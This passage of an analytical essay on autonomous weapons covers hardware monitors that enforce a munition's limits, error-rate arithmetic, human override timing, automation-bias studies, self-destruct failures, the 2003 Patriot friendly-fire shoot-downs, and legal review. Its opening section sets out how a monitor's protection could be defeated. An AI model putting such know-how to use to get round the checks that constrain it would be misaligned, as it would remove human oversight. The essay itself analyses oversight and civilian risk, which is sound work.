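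Running the monitor on a separate processor reduces the risk that an error in the search program will interfere with it. On a shared processor, such an error can overwrite the monitor's memory or take up so much computing time that the monitor runs too late. If the monitor has its own processor, memory and power supply, it can receive proposed commands from the search program without giving that program any way to alter the monitor's memory. The fins and the warhead's firing circuit should also be wired through the monitor so that they respond only to commands it has approved. The firing circuit should lose power if the monitor stops working, because otherwise breaking the monitor would be the easiest way to remove the limits.

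Separate processors may still share a weakness. If both get their position or time from the same satellite receiver, one false signal misleads both. A monitor with its own clock and inertial sensors costs more and adds weight, which matters in a munition that an army wants to buy by the thousand.

All these measures protect the limits against the weapon's own software and, to a lesser extent, against the enemy, but the deploying state can still change those limits. Its technicians can replace the read-only memory, and its officers hold the private key, so a commander who wants a different boundary can sign a new one. An army can therefore have good reason to trust the limits in its own munitions, but that gives no assurance to another government that sees only the outside of the weapon.

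## Limits on use and the ability to stop an attack

Hardware can protect a munition's limits, but a commander still has to choose them. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces* (2022) describes three ways for people to control an autonomous weapon: through its parameters, the environment in which they use it, and interaction with it during use. A commander can arrange the first two before launch, but interaction during use requires a person who is paying attention and a working radio link.

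### Restricting what the weapon can encounter

Suppose 20 civilian vehicles enter the munition's area during its hour of searching, and the classifier has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The expected number of wrong flags is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. A weapon with enough warheads to attack every match would therefore make 0.4 wrong engagements per flight on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

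1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33,

or about 33%. If the commander halves the traffic, by cutting the flight to 30 minutes or leaving out half the roads, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of vehicles in this calculation, while a narrower target type reduces the 2% rate of wrong flags. If the munition ignored wheeled vehicles and that rate fell to 0.5% as a result, the chance would be about 10% even with all 20 vehicles present. Deveraux suggests that a policy could rule out attacks on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. He also warns that allowing attacks only on a few unmistakable targets, such as tracked vehicles and air defences, would make the weapons less useful.

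Halving the flight time also halves the munition's chance of finding the enemy. If two armoured vehicles pass during the hour and the classifier detects 95% of them, it makes 1.9 correct flags and 0.4 wrong ones on average, so 17% of its flags are wrong. In half an hour it makes 0.95 correct flags and 0.2 wrong ones, which is still 17%. If the commander sends a second munition for the other half hour, the average totals return to 1.9 correct flags and 0.4 wrong ones.

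A restriction makes each attack safer only if it excludes a larger share of the civilians than of the targets. If the armoured vehicles have to use a forest track that only four civilian vehicles use in an hour, a munition confined to that track makes the same 1.9 correct flags but only 0.08 wrong ones, so about 4% of its flags are wrong. To draw such an area, the commander needs to know who uses which road.

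The ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, which Persi Paoli and colleagues also describe, is the strictest. The classifier's errors on civilian vehicles would then hardly matter. But the rule would keep the weapons out of most towns and off most roads, where armies do much of their fighting. A 2018 US working paper, which Deveraux cites, gives a more permissive example in which the weapon may operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, because the whole area is a military objective. A delivery van could still drive in, but the commander would expose few civilians.

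Deveraux also proposes a planning checklist in which staff would specify flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact, and narrow the permitted targets for each phase of an operation. The checklist would be more useful if it also required an estimate of civilian traffic. Without one, an officer could complete the checklist and not notice the 33%.

### When errors share a cause

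The figure of 33% assumes that errors on different vehicles are independent. Suppose instead that the classifier still wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles on average, but the rate is 0.5% on nine days out of ten and 15.5% on the tenth, when the sun is low and wet mud covers everything.

| Conditions | Expected wrong flags, 20 vehicles | Chance of at least one, 20 vehicles | Chance of at least one, 10 vehicles |
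|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every day | 0.4 | 33% | 18% |
| Ordinary day, 0.5% | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| Muddy day, 15.5% | 3.1 | 97% | 81% |

Averaged over all ten days, the chance of at least one wrong flag with 20 vehicles is about 18%. The simple calculation therefore overestimates how many flights will include a mistake, but greatly underestimates the risk on the muddy day. Halving the traffic also helps least on that day.

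A cap of one engagement helps most when errors share a cause. On the muddy day, a drone with several warheads would make about three wrong attacks on average, and the cap would limit it to one. But if no real target appears, the chance of a wrong attack is still 97%.

Capping a weapon at one attack reduces the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle if a real target may appear first. Suppose one armoured vehicle passes at a random point among 20 civilian ones, and the weapon has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each civilian vehicle. A weapon that stops after one attack has about an 18% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, compared with a 33% chance of hitting at least one for a weapon that attacks every match.

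A loitering munition has this cap built in, but an army can launch many of them. If it launched 30 on the muddy morning over 30 such areas that the enemy's armour had already left, about 29 would hit civilian vehicles, compared with about three on an ordinary morning. The army could launch five first and check what they hit before launching the rest, although this would take time and probably lose the element of surprise.

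### The seconds available to stop an attack

To override an attack, a human operator has to notice a problem, understand it and decide to intervene. The link then has to transmit the command, and the munition has to turn away or disarm its warhead. All of this must happen before the munition reaches the point where it can no longer abort. If a dive lasts 8 seconds, the munition cannot abort in the last 2, and the operator first sees the match as the dive begins, all these steps have to fit into 6 seconds.

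Studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars give a rough idea of how long people need to intervene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. That average is well under the munition's 6 seconds, but a weapon's operator may need longer than a driver. A driver who hears an alarm may only have to steer or brake, while an operator may have to recognise a tractor in a shaky infrared image.

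Average response times also don't show how often responses are slow. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, with a long tail of slow cases. Suppose the munition's whole override chain takes a median of 4 seconds, and more than 10 seconds one time in ten. If the logarithms of these times follow a normal distribution, the average is 5.2 seconds, which is within the limit, but about 29% of the commands would take effect too late.

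A deliberate pause greatly reduces the share of commands that are late. If the munition circled for 15 seconds between reporting a match and diving, only about 1% would be late. But in that time a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 150 metres and might reach cover, and the enemy would have longer to shoot the munition down.

Air defence often leaves no time to pause for a human decision. A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives about 17 seconds after a radar detects it 5 km away, and the defending weapon has to fire well before that. It is often more useful for people to decide whether to leave the system in automatic mode. That choice mattered when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

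Even a prompt operator will not catch every mistake. If operators recognise 70% of wrong matches from the image, and 71% of their commands take effect in time, they stop about half of the wrong attacks. In the area with 20 civilian vehicles, this reduces the chance of a wrong attack from 33% to about 18%, as much as halving the traffic would.

If the enemy jams the link for the whole hour, that benefit disappears and the chance returns to 33%. Weaker interference can force the radio to repeat messages. If this adds 3 seconds to the chain, the share of late commands rises from 29% to about 66%. Interference that blurs the video would also make wrong matches harder to recognise.

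### One operator and many weapons

Armies want one person to supervise several weapons, since a separate operator for each would limit how many they could use. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, describes a DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. These trials are evidence that the aircraft could carry on without supervision, but a commander with no communications could not have stopped them.

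The number of machines may matter less than the work they create. IEEE Spectrum reports on research that found human commanders of DARPA robot swarms were most often overloaded when they had to create several new tactics or check which vehicles were available to launch. Those tasks involve planning rather than checking targets, but workload could plausibly limit an operator's ability to override an attack too. One operator might manage ten munitions over ten quiet valleys, but two munitions over one road could flag six vehicles in a convoy at the same moment. If each vehicle takes 10 seconds to check, the sixth has to wait 50 seconds, and a munition may have hit it by then.

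### Whether operators question the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that this bias is strongest in the conditions where armies most need autonomy. If so, an operator with an abort button would provide little protection. Recent experiments with military participants are more encouraging, although they tested an easier task than supervising a weapon in flight.

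*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, according to the study's statistical model.

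Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. That figure probably overstates distrust. The 516 cadet trials they counted roughly equal the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so the count seems to include trials in which cadets were already right and kept their answer.

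The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. This is reasonable if the tests were good. But if a munition was tested only on dry ground, a reassuring test report could make an operator slower to intervene when it is used over mud.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study published in July 2026, used a replica of a real system that recommends targets. It involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reprinted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, explains the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, a co-author of the study, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*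 (2026). The difference was largest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and more detailed information removed it. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

A reader of Schneier's post doubted that people behave the same way when researchers are watching, and pointed to reports that Israeli operators approved some recommendations from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They believe the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the commanders' threshold needs at least as much scrutiny as the operators' psychology.

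The choice of participants also affects how much automation bias a study finds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which the workers had no stake. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that found it under similar conditions found a much weaker effect. However, UC Merced's *Study* describes simulated drone strikes in which random advice swayed people's decisions even though they knew it might be wrong.

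Trained people who know that a decision is theirs do not seem to approve whatever a machine suggests, at least for a few minutes in an experiment. Overriding a weapon is harder, because the operator may watch correct matches for hours and then have to interrupt a wrong one without any prompt. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people fail to step in unprompted, because their participants received a prompt each time they could change an answer. They cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so improving a classifier may make its operator worse at supervising it.

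Designers could require the operator to approve each attack, so that the operator's distraction would prevent an attack instead of allowing one. The munition would then no longer be an autonomous weapon, and jamming would stop it from attacking.

### When contact is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a munition will do if its link fails, because nobody will be able to instruct it afterwards. They can program it to continue, return or destroy itself.

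Continuing the attack when the command link is jammed preserves the munition's military value and gives the enemy little to gain by jamming, but it also removes the human override at that moment. A commander who chooses this default should judge the launch as if nobody could intervene, using the 33% figure rather than the 18%. Investigators may also find it hard to check whether an attack was lawful, because weapons working with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

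Returning to base makes most sense for a reusable drone. A drone with an hour of fuel that must keep 15 minutes' worth for the return journey loses a quarter of its search time. Returning also brings a live warhead back towards friendly troops, may lead the enemy to the launch site, and requires navigation signals that the enemy may also be jamming.

A munition that self-destructs when it loses its link doesn't have to fly back, but it is wasted. If the enemy can break the link on half of all flights before the munition finds a target, the army needs twice as many munitions to complete the same number of searches. A hill between the munition and its operator can also break the link.

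Deveraux interprets US policy as requiring a weapon to return or self-destruct if it cannot complete its mission within its parameters and cannot obtain new guidance. He calls this an extra burden for units with poor communications. On his account, losing contact does not by itself trigger the requirement, so a munition still within its area and time limits could continue to attack.

Ending the mission after a set time without contact is a reasonable compromise. If 20 civilian vehicles passed each hour, an average of fewer than two would pass during five minutes without contact, and the chance of wrongly flagging one would be about 3%. Briefly losing contact behind a hill would then rarely end the mission, but sustained jamming would. The munition would still need a dependable way to end its flight safely.

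### What the M85 showed about self-destruction

Armies have long experience of self-destruct mechanisms in a much simpler weapon than an autonomous one, the Israeli M85 bomblet. One type of artillery shell scatters 49 M85s over a target. Each should explode on impact. If one does not, a slow-burning delay should set it off soon afterwards, so that it does not lie in a field until someone picks it up.

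Manufacturers and governments claimed that fewer than 1% of M85 submunitions failed to explode. British commanders who used them in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. At the three sites with enough evidence for a firm estimate, the failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%, or about 13 to 16 times the British figure.

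The sample was not random. Clearance teams reported sites where they had found unexploded bomblets, so any strike that left none would be missing. This bias is too small to explain the result. If the true failure rate were 0.74% and failures were independent, about 30% of shells with 49 bomblets would leave at least one unexploded. Counting only those shells would raise the apparent rate to about 2.4%, still far below 10%. King and colleagues also left out shells that had not opened properly, and including them would have made the results worse.

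Norway's tests in 2006 help explain why the self-destruct mechanism had looked so good. Testers fired 9,408 bomblets at flat, hard gravel, and 104 failed to explode, a rate of 1.11%. The hard ground set off nearly all the others on impact, so the mechanism was tested in only 35 bomblets. It failed in 9 of those, or 26%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 42%. Another 95 bomblets had never armed, so the mechanism could not work in them.

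Testing the whole bomblet was therefore a poor way to test its backup, the self-destruct mechanism. Supporting a failure rate below 1% for that mechanism would have required 299 trials of it without a failure. At the rate it came into play on the gravel, that would have taken about 80,000 bomblets. In Lebanon, about half of the unexploded M85s from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, which means both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed.

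Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study and opposes cluster munitions, reissued it in 2025. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) asserts that no newer cluster munition meaningfully changes the main conclusions. The 10% figure does not carry over directly to loitering munitions, because their electronics can check themselves before launch and far fewer of them are in the air, but it does indicate the scale of the risk. If 300 loitering munitions lost contact and their self-destruct systems failed as often as M85s did in Lebanon, about 30 live warheads would remain on the ground or in the air. At the rate the British assumed, about two would remain.

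Testers can avoid Norway's problem by deliberately cutting the radio link hundreds of times, using munitions that have been through storage, transport and a real launch. They should also cut it during the dive and while the navigation signal is false, since an enemy who jams the link will probably attack the navigation signal too.

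## How autonomous weapons have behaved in service and in trials

Air defences have the longest record of firing without a human decision on each target. Their best-documented failures happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

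### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Commanders had deployed the batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but the batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait began descending from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery's computer matched the flight path to its stored criteria and displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the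 Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq might have. The rules of engagement were too weak to prevent a launch after a misidentification. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited for the Tornado's path to change, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

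The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. It had also not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The last two factors were route and airspace planning that did not account for the Patriots' positions, and misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

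This is unusually good evidence because the investigators had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries. It is weaker evidence about autonomy because, by the British account, the crew launched the missile in response to a machine's wrong classification, rather than the weapon firing by itself.

Soon afterwards a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 near Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and destroyed the radar without hurting anyone. The Defense Science Board reports that he believed the battery was the enemy's. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile...* dates this one day after the Tornado was shot down, while *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts it two days after. The Patriot launched nothing, so we can learn little from the incident about its firing decisions. But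 Trench Art quotes another F-16 pilot who complained that Patriots were regularly locking on to friendly aircraft, which suggests that dangerous mistakes were much more common than shoot-downs.

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the war.

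On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close together could produce "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

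The official summary differs from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile, that each report made the others more confident, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In that version people decided to fire, whereas Hawley describes an automatic engagement set off by an order that nobody intended as a firing order.

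Hawley's version is more convincing on the mechanics because it explains how an aircraft could produce a missile's track, which the official summary does not. However, he was writing 14 years later, and the summary came from a formal investigation. If the ghost-track explanation is right, the batteries' agreement was also much weaker evidence than it seemed, because interaction between their radars had helped create the track they were confirming.

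### Classification, doctrine and supervision

Neither the American review nor the British inquiry divides the blame into percentages, which would be hard to do sensibly because the causes depended on one another. The British board concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented the Tornado's destruction, and thought that a delay probably would have too, so either failure could be given all of the blame. The causes can still be grouped under three headings.

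| Source of failure | Tornado | F/A-18, by Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria and no IFF answer | A false missile track |
| Operating doctrine | Fire early and trust the system | Automatic mode with launchers on standby |
| Supervision | One minute to decide, without the wider air picture | An officer unaware of what his order would do |

Of the eight factors the British identified, only the classification criteria concerned how the Patriot's software judged an object. The others involved people, procedures, missing equipment and the Tornado itself. A range test of the Patriot with working IFF and a good link to headquarters could therefore have succeeded without revealing most of the factors that led to the crew's deaths.

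Much of this was known beforehand. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's account that operational tests had already shown that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The Army had good grounds to expect an accident of this kind, though it could not have known which aircraft would be hit or when.

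The Patriot's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per sortie, per observation or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shoot-downs of friendly aircraft amount to one per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, which puts the rate of fatal errors per observation at around one in a million or lower. The rate per engagement is much higher. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%, and *Machine Failing* counts three incidents among 12 engagements, or 25%, although in one of those three the Patriot was the target.

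These figures are compatible because Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the whole war. With real targets that rare, a tiny error rate per sortie was enough to make friendly aircraft a large share of what the batteries fired at. A commander deciding whether to trust a Patriot's next alarm needed a figure like the 18%, while a pilot deciding whether to fly needed the rate per sortie.

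After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They fired nothing more in that campaign, but they also faced no more ballistic missiles, so the war did not test whether they could still intercept them under this rule. Hawley reports that similar mistakes continued in later tests of Patriot software, especially when the tests departed from the script.

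### Why a good defensive record may not carry over

The Patriot did very well in 2003 against the ballistic missiles it was deployed to stop. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that the batteries did not engage another six missiles because of where they were predicted to land. These results are good evidence that the Patriot could recognise and hit a missile, but they do not show how often it would identify a missile where there was none.

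According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it would encounter little else and commanders would accept almost any risk. The Patriot worked lower down, among ordinary aircraft. Early Army studies found that its automatic logic coped too poorly with unusual or ambiguous cases to be used against aircraft, and the first instructions to units were not to use it.

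The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war but calls them anecdotal. The Army remembered that automatic mode seemed to work. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' awareness of the wider air picture.

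Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun, usually works in an even simpler environment, where a fast object flying low and straight at a warship is nearly always a missile. Suppose a defensive system wrongly classifies 1 in 10,000 harmless objects as a threat. If 10 harmless objects come within range during a month at sea, the expected number of false alarms is 0.001, and at that rate the ship's captain could serve an entire career without discovering the fault. If 41,000 come within range, as many as there were coalition sorties in 2003, the expected number is about four.

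A weapon's surroundings can be complicated even at sea. In February 1991, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an enemy missile. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri. The gun had detected an object that resembled a threat but had no way to identify what was behind it.

A more serious failure occurred in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The engagement was not autonomous, because the crew decided to fire, but they relied on Aegis, a highly automated combat system. *Machine Failing* describes one reconstruction in which Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. When the crew looked up the old number, the computer may have given them data on a US Navy aircraft that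 was landing on a carrier, which would explain why several of them believed the airliner was descending towards the ship. This reconstruction is plausible but unproven. If it is correct, the mix-up could not have happened without other aircraft in the area.

How an autonomous weapon performs also depends on the organisation using it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that two organisations can employ similar technology in very different ways. A navy that keeps its automatic mode for emergencies may therefore build up a good record that another service cannot reproduce by buying the same equipment. Good practice does not prevent every mistake. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg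 shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024, and that both airmen ejected safely.

A defensive system can also fail by doing nothing. In 1991 a Patriot system did not intercept a missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error in its software had grown as the system ran continuously, until the radar could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

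### Guided drones in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine use automatic terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video link and selects a vehicle on the screen, then the software steers the drone over the last stretch. This helps most against jamming, which tends to cut the link just as the drone approaches its target. Under the usual definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the particular vehicle.

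In the best-known estimate, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit without the guidance and one or two with it. The gain is believable given the amount of jamming at the front, but the figures are broad wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial. Units do not assign guided and unguided drones to missions at random, and a unit that gets the newer drones may also have better pilots.

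These percentages also measure hits on targets that pilots chose, so they provide almost no evidence about whether software could have chosen the targets itself. Nor do they show what happened to the 20–30% of guided drones that missed, since a drone that fell in a field and one that hit a neighbouring car would both count as failures.

Depending on its design, a guided drone that loses sight of its target may break off, fly on to where it expects the target to be, or search the image for the target and lock on again. If it loses sight of a vehicle 200 metres away and flies on at 25 metres per second, it needs 8 seconds to arrive, by which time a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second could have moved 80 metres. If it searches the image and locks on to a different vehicle that looks similar, it has selected a target that no person approved, and has become an autonomous weapon for the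 last few seconds of its flight. By then, jamming may have left the pilot unable to correct it.

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, an August 2026 campaign paper by Stop Killer Robots, states that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but it gives no hit rates or error rates. The campaign may mean the same drones that Amodei called partially autonomous. Some of Ukraine's most famous successes, those of its explosive boats, are also poor evidence for autonomy because people control most of the boats remotely.

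### American trials in 2025

The US Navy wants swarms of drone boats that can move without human command, which would be more ambitious than Ukraine's boats. In a July 2025 test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat hitting a wave, riding over the first boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. The boats came from two rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea.

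Reuters reporter David Jeans, who revealed the collision, also described an accident a few weeks earlier. A support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. One anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the separate software that was supposed to steer them. Only that source supports this explanation, though the video confirms the collision itself.

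The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and integrity of its product. The Navy and both boat manufacturers declined to comment on the accidents.

In another failure, in May 2025, more than a dozen unmanned boats running Lattice, control software made by the American company Anduril, automatically went idle because they did not follow their instructions. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Going idle was arguably the right response to a fault, but the July collision shows that an idle boat is safe only if the boats around it can detect and avoid it. Designers who treat idling as the safe default therefore have to consider how the rest of the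 group will respond.

Two of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out reconnaissance or attack a target, crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. One nosedived 8,000 feet and the other went into a spiral. Developers do crash prototypes, and a crash on a test range is much better than one in war. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company called reports of test failures part of a wave of critical coverage and pointed to the hundreds of drones it had supplied to Ukraine. The number supplied does not show how well the drones flew.

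A later report was more favorable to Anduril. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026) reports hit rates of 100% in live-fire tests against targets at sea. This is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. The OECD does not present it as its official view, and it does not give the number of shots. Three hits in three shots would rule out only miss rates above about 63%, and ten in ten would rule out those above 26%. A drone also has little opportunity to attack the wrong thing when its target is on open water.

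These American failures were in propulsion, communication and flight, and none involved a weapon choosing a wrong target. An autonomous weapon can break down in the same ways as other machines before its classifier has any effect.

### Gaps in the public record

In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating troops the previous year. The panel described the Kargu-2 as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but it did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked in that mode or that one had killed anybody. Many news reports nevertheless treated the episode as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer, STM, later denied that the drone would attack without an operator's command.

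An outsider watching a drone attack cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target, because the drone's final dive looks the same either way. Investigators might be able to tell from the wreck if the drone's memory survived. Otherwise they would need the operator's logs, which the army that holds them has little reason to publish.

The armies that know the most about how these weapons perform are often unwilling to discuss it. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, claims that Altius drones have destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The British defence ministry says that Ukraine's navy is satisfied with them, but DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025 but would not discuss how they performed. These refusals are reasonable in wartime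 or under threat of invasion, but they leave the public with praise from sellers and donors and no launch count to compare it with.

First reports can also be wrong. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* reported that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American fighters. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot on board may have fired the missiles. Anyone who counted the losses as a failure of automated defences on the first day would probably have had to correct the count. Incident databases repeat such errors and introduce others. AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* calls the Patriot a Navy system, although the Army operated it. It also states that an operator fired the missiles, which Hawley disputes.

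The Patriot cases are well documented largely because the victims were allies. The British board had access to American witnesses and said the US Army's cooperation had made an accurate account possible. Even so, the Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and Central Command took 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. If a loitering munition killed a farmer on his tractor behind enemy lines, there would be no joint inquiry, and the army that launched it might record that it had destroyed an armoured vehicle.

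## Legal review, software changes and outside checks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies even if the party never publishes how its weapons performed. The legal review can stop a bad weapon or restrict where commanders use it. But reviewers examine one version of the weapon, and engineers may replace its software several times before anyone launches it.

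### What reviewers decide

The protocol lets each state choose its reviewers. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the reviewer may be a standing committee, a single defence official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Reviewers must know the relevant law, including human rights and environmental law as well as IHL, and understand the weapon well enough to question its engineers. A commander at the front can rarely understand a trained classifier that well, so the review of a loitering munition realistically belongs in a ministry.

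The duty begins as soon as a state studies a weapon, although a review at that stage can be brief. Reviews usually become more thorough during development. Starting early helps because changes are still cheap. A lawyer who notices that a planned munition has no area limit can ask for one before engineers build the flight computer.

Reviewers first check whether Article 36 covers the item. It covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, and a sensor or program that is integral to an attack counts as part of the weapon. Buchan argues that software that only recommends targets to people is a means of warfare and also needs review. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so it conducts reviews as a matter of policy, and it reviews only weapons and weapon systems. It therefore might not review a language model that proposed a munition's target types for an officer to approve.

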